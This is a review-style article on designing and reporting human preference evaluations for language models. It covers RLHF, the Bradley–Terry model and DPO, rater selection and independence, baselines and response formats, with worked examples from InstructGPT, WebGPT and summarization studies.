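# Human preference evaluations in language model and preference-learning research: design and reporting

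## What a human preference evaluation is

A human preference evaluation is a test in which people compare texts from different systems and say which they like better. Researchers use it on language models, the programs behind chatbots and automatic summarizers, when a task has no answer key. Writing a summary or giving advice is such a task, because the result can be good in several ways at once. Automatic scores are crude substitutes for a reader's judgment. ROUGE, a long-standing score for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one a person wrote, so a good summary in different words scores badly. Researchers who train a model on human preferences therefore usually support their claim of improvement with a result from such a test, for example that people preferred the new model's text in 61% of comparisons.

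### From one post to a win rate

The 61% figure comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project that trained models to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, a 20-year-old man is about to go on his first ever date, cycling to the beach, and asks what to bring and what to do there. The post is the prompt, or input to the model. The two responses being compared are the man's own summary and one by a model trained on human feedback. His begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified." The model wrote "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach," and then asked for tips.

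A rater, the person who judges, first reads each summary without the post and writes down what it seems to mean. Stiennon and colleagues added this step because it exposes ambiguities that a reader who already knows the story would miss. For example, a reader of the man's own summary could easily conclude that a three-year relationship has just ended, whereas he writes that he had a girlfriend for three years and never went on a date with her. The rater then reads the post and marks a nine-point scale that runs from confidence that one summary is better to confidence that the other is. Written instructions list what to consider, from the essence of the post at the top to style at the bottom, and items nearer the top count for more.

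In a pairwise comparison, a rater chooses between two texts, here the model's summary of a post and the poster's own summary, which serves as the baseline. If the rater prefers the model's summary, the model wins that comparison. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins over many posts. A fairly small model trained on feedback won 61% of comparisons against the posters' summaries, while a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate such summaries won 43%. The preference margin, written δ, is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, so a measured win rate of 61% gives an estimated δ of 11 percentage points.

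A single judgment is weak evidence because raters often disagree. In this evaluation, they agreed with each other 73% of the time (the inter-rater agreement), compared with the 50% expected by chance. Researchers can also ask for a Likert rating, which scores a single response on a scale such as 1 to 7. Stiennon and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons but relied on comparisons for training. They built on the method of Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, who had noticed in early trials that people struggle to make fine distinctions consistently when giving numerical scores (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019).

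### Learning from comparisons

Developers can also use judgments like that rater's to train a model. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Finally, they have the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

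A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the rater's choice to the reward model's number:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A − r_B. The function σ converts this difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

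Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that each response has a fixed worth. A rater perceives that worth plus a random error and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, these assumptions give the formula exactly. The derivation also assumes that the underlying preferences are consistent, so that a rater who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. No set of scores can fit raters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

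Published win rates allow a rough check of the formula, with whole systems in place of single responses. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained model, human-written summaries, and lead-3, a trivial baseline that copies the first three sentences of the text. On Reddit posts, lead-3 beat the human summaries 97% of the time, and the trained model beat lead-3 45% of the time. If both win rates are converted to score gaps and added, the formula predicts that the trained model beats the human summaries 96% of the time, which matches the measured rate. On news articles, the same calculation gives 84%, which also matches. The fit is worse for a comparison with another of their models on Reddit posts, where the formula predicts 71% and the measured rate is 80%.

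To fit a reward model, researchers use the formula to infer scores from observed preferences. For each comparison, Stiennon and colleagues computed −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), a penalty that shrinks as the preferred summary's score rises relative to the other's. The penalty is 0.31 when the preferred summary scores 1 point higher and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty.

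The language model then practises against these scores. For a response y to a prompt x it receives

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the weight of the second term. That term works as a leash, keeping the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. Stiennon and colleagues tried loosening it. Light optimization produced summaries that raters liked better. With more, the raters' preference fell away from what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of a better model, and somebody has to go back and ask people.

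In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to the varied requests of OpenAI's customers, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Their raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

A year later Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result: the model that earns the most reward, net of the leash term, gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving that for the reward gives

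r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is awkward to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a penalty on the language model itself, with y_w the response that the rater preferred and y_l the one that lost:

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

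Training on it makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

Both methods are now one part of a longer process. Lambert places them alongside training on example responses and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and testing those qualities also requires someone's judgment.

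### Three jobs for human judgments

Stiennon and colleagues used human judgments in three ways. They trained the reward model on a collection that grew to 64,832 comparisons. They tested the finished models, which produced the 61% result. They also validated automatic metrics, which score an item without a human judge, by measuring how often each metric picked the same summary as the raters. ROUGE agreed with the raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained without human feedback, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained with it.

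Preference judgments used for training, testing and validation are easy to confuse because raters do almost the same thing for each, reading two texts and picking one. But the judgments support quite different inferences. Training judgments set the target, test judgments are supposed to show that the model hit it, and validation judgments are supposed to show that a cheaper score can replace people next time. If the same raters make all three kinds of judgment under the same instructions and on the same prompts, any bias they have affects all three. Suppose they favor responses that sound confident. The reward model learns to score such responses highly, and the language model learns to produce them. The raters then prefer those responses in the test, and the reward model agrees with the raters. The test results and the agreement with raters both improve, though the responses may be no better.

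Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem. They hired raters through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and used the same pool and instructions for training and for the final test, which they called "perilous". Their model beat the human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts, largely by copying. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Raters slightly preferred Lead-3, which only copies, to the model. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying, and raters can verify a copied sentence very quickly.

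The raters' preference had some basis. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries for accuracy, 26 passed, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. But the researchers had wanted a summarizer, and they concluded that their raters had been measuring something else. They found this out by reading the output and counting copied sentences, since the 96% figure could not have shown it.

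Ouyang and colleagues took several steps to separate evaluation from training. Their test prompts came from customers whose prompts were absent from the training data, so a model could not do well just by having trained on the same requests. They told raters to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A team of about 40 contractors both supplied the training data and did the main evaluation, but a separate group of raters who had supplied no training data favored InstructGPT at about the same rate. These are good precautions against a model that has merely fitted its own labelers, but they would not catch a weakness that both groups share, such as missing an error in a subject that neither knows.

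Since then, machines have taken over much of the testing. In an early example, Rafailov and colleagues computed their main win rates with GPT-4, then a leading language model, as an LLM judge (a model prompted to compare responses in place of a person), and ran a smaller human study to check whether its verdicts matched people's. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found that by 2025, LLM judges appeared in more papers on text generation than human raters did. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers increasingly use human judgments to check the judges. Flaws in a human comparison matter more when it is used this way, because they can mislead readers about every model the judge later scores rather than about a single model.

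### What a win rate refers to

A win rate depends on the baseline, and the choice of baseline can affect it more than changes to the model do. The largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from, in 85% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompts, the same InstructGPT model won only 71%. Ziegler and colleagues' Reddit summarizer won 96% of comparisons against the human summaries but 45% against the lead-3 baseline on the same task.

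The figure depends just as much on the raters, prompts and instructions. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, doing paid work under instructions that the researchers wrote. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers do not claim that these customers are typical of everyone who uses language models. The raters had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted, and could guess wrong.

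A few dozen screened contractors compared model responses to requests that OpenAI's customers had typed into a test interface. Told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 prompted without worked examples in about 85% of comparisons. "People prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3" is thus a loose summary of the finding.

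## Choosing raters and separating them from training raters

The contractors who judged InstructGPT had also written and ranked examples used to train it, so their approval is weaker evidence than approval from raters who had no part in its training. How much new raters help depends on what they share with the training raters, such as an employer or a set of instructions. The table lists five common arrangements and the claim that a win under each one supports.

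| Who rates | What a win supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The training raters | The model learned what these people reward | Whether anyone else would agree |
| New raters from the same vendor, with the same instructions | The preference does not depend on those individuals | Tastes common to the vendor's workforce, and the effect of the instructions |
| New raters with minimal instructions | People who never learned the researchers' criteria also prefer the model | Which criteria they used instead |
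| Domain experts | The responses satisfy people who can spot errors | Whether ordinary users like them |
| The users who wrote the prompts | The responses satisfied the people who asked | Errors that the users cannot detect |

The rows overlap and are not a strict ranking. A chemist who helped train a model is both an expert and a training rater, and a user who knows what they wanted may not know whether the answer is true. The most informative design has two groups of raters judge the same responses, because that is the only way for a reader to see how much the verdict depends on who gives it.

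Reusing the training raters costs less because they already know the task. Ziegler and colleagues did this and warned readers about it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers had crowdworkers hold conversations with pairs of models and choose the better responses. They converted the choices into Elo scores, as used in chess, where the difference between two scores predicts who wins. Crowdworkers also supplied the training comparisons, and the researchers discarded any comparison in either set about which a worker was unsure. They do not mention using a separate group of people for the test. Without one, the scores support only the claim in the table's top row.

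### InstructGPT's two groups of raters

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing site, after a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own answers on each task. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate requests, which needed an average grade of about 6 out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The candidates who passed made the judgments behind the win rates of 85% (±3 percentage points, 95% confidence interval) over GPT-3 and 71% (±4) over GPT-3 with worked examples.

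The held-out raters, who had supplied no training data, came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test. The researchers called this comparison an initial study. Both groups compared each model with the same baseline, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on human demonstrations, so the held-out test does not directly repeat the 85% and 71% comparisons. In the published chart, the two groups ranked the models in a similar order, and every InstructGPT model also did far better than the GPT-3 models among held-out raters.

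The held-out raters also agreed with one another more often than the training raters did (77.3 ± 1.3% of the time against 72.6 ± 1.5%). This is surprising because the held-out raters had not been screened, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. They may have judged easier pairs. The screening test did not produce a group with unusually high agreement.

In another experiment, the researchers divided their training raters into five groups with about the same amount of data each, trained a reward model on the comparisons from four groups, and tested it on the fifth. They left out each group in turn and repeated the procedure from three random starting points. The reward models picked the preferred response 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time for raters in their training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% for raters in the group left out. An appendix swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake, since a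 model should not predict unfamiliar raters better than those it was trained on. Guessing would score 50%, so the reward models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for unfamiliar raters.

### What the held-out test leaves untested

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models are not simply overfitting to their training raters. The evidence is good for individual quirks, since most of what the reward model learned from some raters also applied to others. However, half of the screening test measured agreement with the researchers, so the training raters were chosen partly because they thought as the researchers did. The five-fold experiment could not test whether this selection produced the result. The held-out raters were not screened and reached much the same verdict, which makes it unlikely that it did.

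When the researchers surveyed their contractors, 19 replied. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree. If people with this background like a formal tone, new raters from the same vendors probably will too, and testing with them will not show whether other readers find it stiff.

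Instructions can have the same effect, and InstructGPT is a likely example. When asked what would happen if you fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, which may have led raters to favor responses that hedged, and that the reward model learned this pattern. The held-out raters presumably worked from the same instructions. If so, they would have rewarded hedging too, which would have raised InstructGPT's win rate with both groups of raters.

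So the result supports only the second row of the table. Ouyang and colleagues are fairly open about this, and say that broader groups of users, as well as prompts on which people disagree, still need study.

### New raters with few instructions

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) changed both the raters and their instructions. The project trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The project's regular raters had a detailed procedure, much of it optional, for judging the sources and marking each claim as supported or unsupported before giving a verdict. Each comparison took them about ten minutes. These raters preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time over answers that people had written using the same browser.

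The researchers worried that such criteria might not match those of real readers, so they hired new contractors who did not know the detailed instructions to compare the model's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers. These raters had to say which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow, and which would be more helpful to the person who asked, using a search engine to check any claim that was not obvious. Reddit answers rarely cite sources, so the researchers also stripped the citations from the model's answers. The model won 69% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

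This looks like the stronger result, with a higher win rate from more independent raters. Nakano and colleagues nevertheless considered it less meaningful than the comparison with human demonstrators, and gave four reasons:

- Facts are hard to check without references, even with a search engine, and often require expertise.
- With so few instructions, it is harder to know which criteria the raters applied.
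- The model's style still differed from that of Reddit users, so raters could partly tell the sources apart. Some Reddit answers also contained links that raters had orders not to follow, which may have counted against those answers.
- People on the forum want original, simplified explanations, which the researchers had not set out to reward, and many questions there attract only a few low-effort answers.

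The doubt about criteria applies well beyond WebGPT. Detailed instructions make a verdict easy to interpret but tie it to the researchers' idea of quality. With minimal instructions, the verdict depends less on that idea, but a win may reflect anything from accuracy to length. Readers cannot tell from the two win rates how much the instructions mattered, because the baseline, the raters and the treatment of citations also changed. Having both groups of raters judge the same pairs would have helped.

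### Raters who judge by a different standard

Using new raters for evaluation guards against a model that has overfitted to its training raters' preferences. But raters can also fail because they never shared the researchers' idea of quality, as happened to Ziegler and colleagues, whose summarizer won comparisons by copying from the source text. Scale AI had first taught the task to a few trusted raters. It then used items on which several of them agreed as hidden tests for a larger freelance workforce, and dropped freelancers who did badly. This system keeps the freelancers' judgments consistent with those of the trusted raters, but it cannot correct a mistaken idea of quality that the trusted raters hold.

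The researchers later measured the gap by having two of the authors answer 100 items that raters had already answered. Each item asked for the best of four responses, so random choices would match 25% of the time. On Reddit summaries, two authors made the same choice 61% of the time and two raters 46% of the time, but an author and a rater only 38% of the time. Raters thus seem to have agreed with each other more than with the authors, as would happen if the raters shared a different standard. The 38% figure has a margin of error of five points either way, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive. The pattern did not appear on a simpler task, picking the most cheerful continuation of a story, where an author and a rater matched 44% of the time and two raters 38%.

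Stiennon and colleagues designed their project to avoid repeating this problem. They compared many summaries themselves before writing instructions. New raters went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept the job only if they worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Raters who passed could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours, or occasionally on a video call. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's items came from a common pool, so the researchers could compare raters and show them where they disagreed. The researchers fired the worst performers.

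They also checked for drift, a gradual change in the raters' standards. Most batches contained some comparisons between the human-written summaries and summaries from a model trained only to imitate them. A change in the raters' preference between the two would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the preference stayed roughly constant.

On a subset of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time (margins are one standard error). In the evaluation that produced the 61% win rate, raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another.

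This success also changes what the win rate means. Stiennon and colleagues define their goal as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and explain that they hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. The raters stood in for the researchers, so the 61% is an estimate of how often the researchers would have preferred the model's summary. That claim is clear and others can check it, but it concerns the preferences of a handful of people at OpenAI, and the study did not ask Reddit's readers for theirs.

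Selecting raters for agreement can also exclude careful raters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe checking raters against experts as the industry's usual form of quality control, and argue that it works poorly for preferences because raters can legitimately differ. In their model, a rater either considers an item properly or flips a coin. If careful raters match an expert 73% of the time, a rater who flips a coin on half the items will match 0.5 × 73% + 0.5 × 50% = 61.5% of the time. A careful rater with unusual tastes could get the same score, and a 65% cutoff would exclude both.

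Liu and colleagues propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves. This should separate the two cases, because careful raters tend to repeat their own choices more often than raters who choose at random. The check would not have helped Ziegler and colleagues, though, since raters who always reward copying are perfectly consistent. Catching a shared misunderstanding still requires comparing the raters' choices with the researchers' own.

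Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking raters for something less ambiguous than a choice, such as a description or correction of a summary's flaws. Two people may disagree about which flaw matters most but agree that both are real.

### Separating the prompts

Independent raters are little help if the model was trained on the test prompts. Ouyang and colleagues tested only on prompts from customers absent from the training data. This avoided near-copies of training prompts, since one customer may send the same template repeatedly with small changes. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and accepted at most 200 from any one customer so that no customer's requests could dominate. Their test set held about 3,200 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average.

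A prompt can also favor one of the models. The customers had typed their requests into an interface that ran early versions of InstructGPT, so they phrased many of them as instructions. GPT-3 handled instructions poorly and did better when the prompt set up a pattern for it to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that breaks off after the second. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This check takes little work and is worth considering for anyone who draws test prompts from their own product's users.

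Nakano and colleagues faced another kind of leak, because their model could search the web and find the Reddit answers used as the baseline. They removed Reddit and Quora from the search results and blocked any page that shared a run of ten words with the question or the reference answer. They also used separate questions for each stage of training.

When raters write their own prompts during the test, the prompts are at least new. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reports signs that its crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used in training. The paper therefore uses the reward model to score those conversations directly, because the model's scores during training came from a different mix of prompts.

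### Users who judge their own requests

Annotators marked the customer's intent as unclear in 7.9% of InstructGPT's test prompts, and raters may have misread the intent of others without noticing. Users who judge responses to their own requests know what they meant.

In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected judgments both from raters who had not written the requests and from people who had. Their system answers a request with a small interactive web page instead of text. In the main study, paid participants recruited through Prolific judged responses to 100 requests written by the language model Claude 3.7. They preferred the web page to a chat reply from Claude 3.7 in 84% of cases, and to one from GPT-4o in 69%. In a follow-up, 76 people each contributed five requests typical of their own use and judged the responses to them. They preferred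 the web page in 50.8% of cases and the chat reply in 41.1%, and called the rest ties.

The system's lead over the chat reply was 72 and 39 percentage points in the two main comparisons, and about 10 in the follow-up. The whole drop shouldn't be attributed to the raters, because the follow-up differed in other ways. It used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to produce both the web pages and the chat replies. It also counted individual verdicts, whereas the main study used the majority verdict of three raters, and taking a majority tends to push a win rate away from 50%. The requests were different too. Claude 3.7, which also powered the system under test, had written the original set, and that set deliberately included many interactive tasks, which suit a web page. Chen and colleagues see the follow-up as reinforcing their main result, and the direction is the same. The smaller lead is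 the better guide for someone deciding whether to give real users such a system.

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports a larger evaluation by users, for models that write Basque. The researchers invited Basque speakers of any level to take part. Participants wrote prompts, compared two models' responses, and judged content and language separately, producing 12,890 judgments. They also had to report their education and their command of Basque. Most of those who accepted the open invitation had a university degree and a high or native level of the language. They knew what they meant by their own prompts, but they were not a representative sample of Basque speakers.

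### Experts

Like users, most hired raters cannot catch errors in subjects they don't know. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. That is sensible, but it leaves some of the most demanding requests out of the win rate. If raters may skip items, the paper should report how often they did so and on which topics.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human comparisons for training reward models, used expert raters. The researchers required a relevant degree for science and technology prompts, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages. Three to five people judged each item, and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most closely. This may give a reward model a cleaner training signal, but in an evaluation it would remove real disagreement and make the result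 look more certain than it is.

If specialists chose the training responses, the evaluation also needs raters with more expertise. General crowdworkers can miss errors that the specialists tried to teach the model to avoid.

### Colleagues, students and demographic balance

A paper's own authors are the most convenient raters. Ziegler and colleagues routinely labeled results themselves during their project because they knew they would try to do the task honestly. But they felt "epistemically uneasy" about publishing those numbers, and made an exception only for the check of whether summaries were accurate. That exception seems reasonable, because an author's hopes are less likely to influence a judgment of whether a statement appears in the source than a judgment of which summary is nicer.

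Colleagues are only slightly more independent. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025), a study of errors in datasets of subjective labels, asked six colleagues to choose between a dataset's label and a language model's, presented in random order. The paper says it used six people to gather as many perspectives as possible, but all six were male student researchers between 20 and 28. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) recruited 100 students from one university to compare AI-written answers with real ones from a question-and-answer platform. The students regularly used such platforms, which makes them more suitable than students in general but not necessarily typical of the platform's users.

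The usual remedy is demographic stratification, in which researchers recruit a fixed number of people from each group, by age, sex or country for example, in proportion to the population they want to describe. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), which concerns training models for people with conflicting values, partly follows this approach. The researchers balanced men and women when selecting raters and admitted residents of the United States and China, but most of the 34 participants lived in the United States, and the 30 outside recruits were all between 18 and 40. Splitting so small a group by country and sex would leave only a few people in some cells.

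Employment law can also restrict how researchers choose raters. Ouyang and colleagues report that they could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so their screening test asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they understood. A candidate may understand what offends a group without belonging to it.

When opinions vary, both the number of raters per item and who they are matter. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' responses are, collected 25 ratings for each response that people scored. With that many ratings, researchers can tell whether an average of 3 out of 5 reflects general indifference or a split between people who liked the response and people who disliked it. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single rater, so they could not show such splits. However, the *Artificial Hivemind* raters all had English as their first language,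 so even 25 ratings show only how opinions vary within one part of the population.

### Screening and pay

Screening should remove raters who are not trying without removing those who merely disagree with the others. Chen and colleagues admitted only raters with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 90%. Some of their questionnaires included an attention check, a page with instructions to select one option throughout, and they discarded all the work of anyone who failed it. They also discarded judgments that contradicted the rater's own written comments. When a rater often disagreed with the others, they looked for signs of random clicking before excluding that person. This takes more work than an automatic cutoff, but it helps keep careful raters who hold minority views.

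Each filter also narrows the group that the result describes. Chen and colleagues' 428 raters were all employed native English speakers in the United States who had at least a bachelor's degree and regularly used chatbots. Their preferences may be a poor guide to those of people using a chatbot for the first time.

A paper should report how the judging was distributed among raters, because the number of raters alone can be misleading. Nakano and colleagues collected demonstrations and comparisons from 56 contractors, but the five most active supplied about half of the data. When a few people do most of the judging, the win rate depends heavily on their tastes.

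Paying raters a fixed amount per item gives them a reason to find shortcuts, such as checking whether a summary's sentences appear in the source. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, and Nakano and colleagues also paid for time worked. Recent hourly rates on Prolific include about $15 for *Artificial Hivemind* and $16 for Chen and colleagues' main study.

Hourly pay does not entirely remove the temptation to take shortcuts, since raters may still find a task dull. Nakano and colleagues surveyed their contractors during the project and asked whether they had come up with any shortcuts and, if so, what they were. Asking takes almost no effort, and Ziegler and colleagues might have learned about the copying much sooner if they had done so.

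## How responses are shown to raters

After choosing the raters, a designer has to decide what they will see and which answers they can give. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, recommends first deciding exactly which quality to measure, because a vague question can make even careful raters disagree. The designer then chooses a response format, and the table lists the usual ones.

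| Format | What the rater does | Sign in the data that it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks the better of two responses | On close pairs, choices follow screen position or length |
| Choice with ties | Picks one response or calls them equal | Some raters call most pairs equal and others almost none |
| Graded preference | Picks one and says by how much, or how surely | Raters use only the ends or only the middle of the scale |
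| Ranking | Orders several responses from best to worst | Raters agree on the top and bottom but not on the middle |
| Best-and-worst choice | Picks the best and the worst of several responses | Most of the systems of interest end up in the middle |
| Likert rating | Scores each response separately | Most responses get the same one or two scores |

### Choosing between two responses

The main argument for a forced choice is that it makes raters compare responses more carefully. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that NVIDIA collected for training reward models. Raters first scored two responses for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then had to call one slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers left out a tie option to discourage raters from avoiding a judgment. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters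 still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so the forced choice picked up differences that the scores had missed.

The argument against omitting a tie option is that raters who see no difference still have to pick a response. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, raters prefer the new model 36 times and the baseline 24 times, and have no preference in the other 40. If a tie counts as half a win, the new model's win rate is 56%. Without a tie option, the win rate will be about the same if indifferent raters choose at random, but readers won't learn that 40 pairs were too close to call. If indifferent raters instead tend to pick the longer response, and the new model's responses are longer, it might win 30 of those 40 comparisons, giving it a win rate of 66%.

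A forced choice is better suited to collecting training data than to evaluation, where "no difference" is a finding. Some raters may use a tie option to avoid hard decisions, which shows up as large differences between raters in how often they choose it.

A tie button also needs a single meaning. In *Aligning Model Evaluations with Human Preferences* (2024), raters could choose "About the Same" when two responses were equally good or when neither satisfied them. Many of these answers could therefore mean that both models are good or that both are bad. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including a separate option for pairs in which neither response was valid.

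Graded scales record more than which response a rater prefers, but the designer has to say whether the grades measure the size of the difference or the rater's confidence, because raters who aren't told will mix the two. A rater can be certain that one response is slightly better, or suspect that it is much better without being able to check. A scale from "slightly better" to "much better" measures the size of the difference, whereas the slider that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries measures confidence.

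### Ranking several responses

Ranking saves reading time because the rater reads the prompt once and judges many responses to it. However, all K(K−1)/2 pairs in a ranking of K responses come from one person's reading of one prompt, so they are not independent evidence. A rater who misunderstood the request may get most of them wrong.

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model, they found that comparisons from the same prompt were correlated. Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the model overfit in a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together. Similarly, if an analyst counts every pair in an evaluation as an independent judgment, the margin of error will be too small.

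In best-and-worst choice, raters partly rank the responses by picking only the best and the worst. With four responses, the two picks determine the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two. This works well for finding the strongest and weakest of many systems. It is less useful for testing whether a new model beats a particular baseline, since both may land in the middle.

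### Scoring one response at a time

Unlike comparisons, ratings can show whether a response is good. A model may win 80% of its comparisons because the baseline is poor. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) adds that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and that the value of comparisons depends heavily on which items the researchers pair.

People use rating scales differently, so one rater may give a 3 to a response that another would give a 4. A five-point scale also forces many unequal responses into the same score. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) concludes that comparisons need significantly fewer judgments than ratings when the aim is a fine-grained ranking.

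Training raters on examples can reduce the first problem. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), raters saw sample responses spanning the 1-to-5 scale and had to reach at least 80% agreement with experts' scores before starting. This makes the scores easier to interpret but also ties them to the experts' standard.

### Why comparisons and ratings can disagree

Pairwise comparisons and individual ratings can rank the same systems differently even if every rater is careful and consistent. A win rate measures only how often one system's response is better, while an average rating also depends on how much better it is. Suppose model A scores 5 on seven prompts and 1 on three, and model B scores 4 on all ten. A wins 70% of the comparisons, but its average is 3.8 and B's is 4.0. Both results are correct, but B is the better choice for a developer whose main concern is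 avoiding very bad responses.

Raters also differ in strictness. A harsh rater and a lenient one may prefer the same response but score it 2 and 4. Comparisons cancel out this difference, but it can distort average ratings, especially if the harsh rater saw more of one model's responses. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested both methods outside language models by having five experts judge the same paintings each way. The experts agreed more closely when comparing paintings than when scoring them from 1 to 5, on all four measures of agreement. The researchers still kept the ratings on which experts agreed, because comparisons alone gave no absolute standard.

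Finally, people may notice different things when they see two responses together. In an early test, reported in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, both singly and in pairs. The two sets of scores implied inconsistent orders in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of this inconsistency is probably noise, since raters easily change their scores for responses of similar quality on a second look. Wang and colleagues later found a much closer match when raters scored two responses and then compared them in the same task, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. That agreement may be partly artificial, because raters who have just scored one response higher are unlikely to prefer the other.

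### Two tests of format

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested three formats for rating news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German. In the first, professional translators marked every error in one translation at a time, with its type and severity, and a formula turned the errors into a score. In the second, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, they compared two translations on a five-point scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, without marking errors.

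The same three translators judged each translation in all three formats. For each language pair, the researchers chose five pairs of systems of similar quality, since those are the hardest to tell apart. The last row of the table gives the number of system pairs that differed statistically significantly at the 5% level. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

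| | Errors, one translation | Errors, side by side | Preference, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| System pairs separated, out of 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

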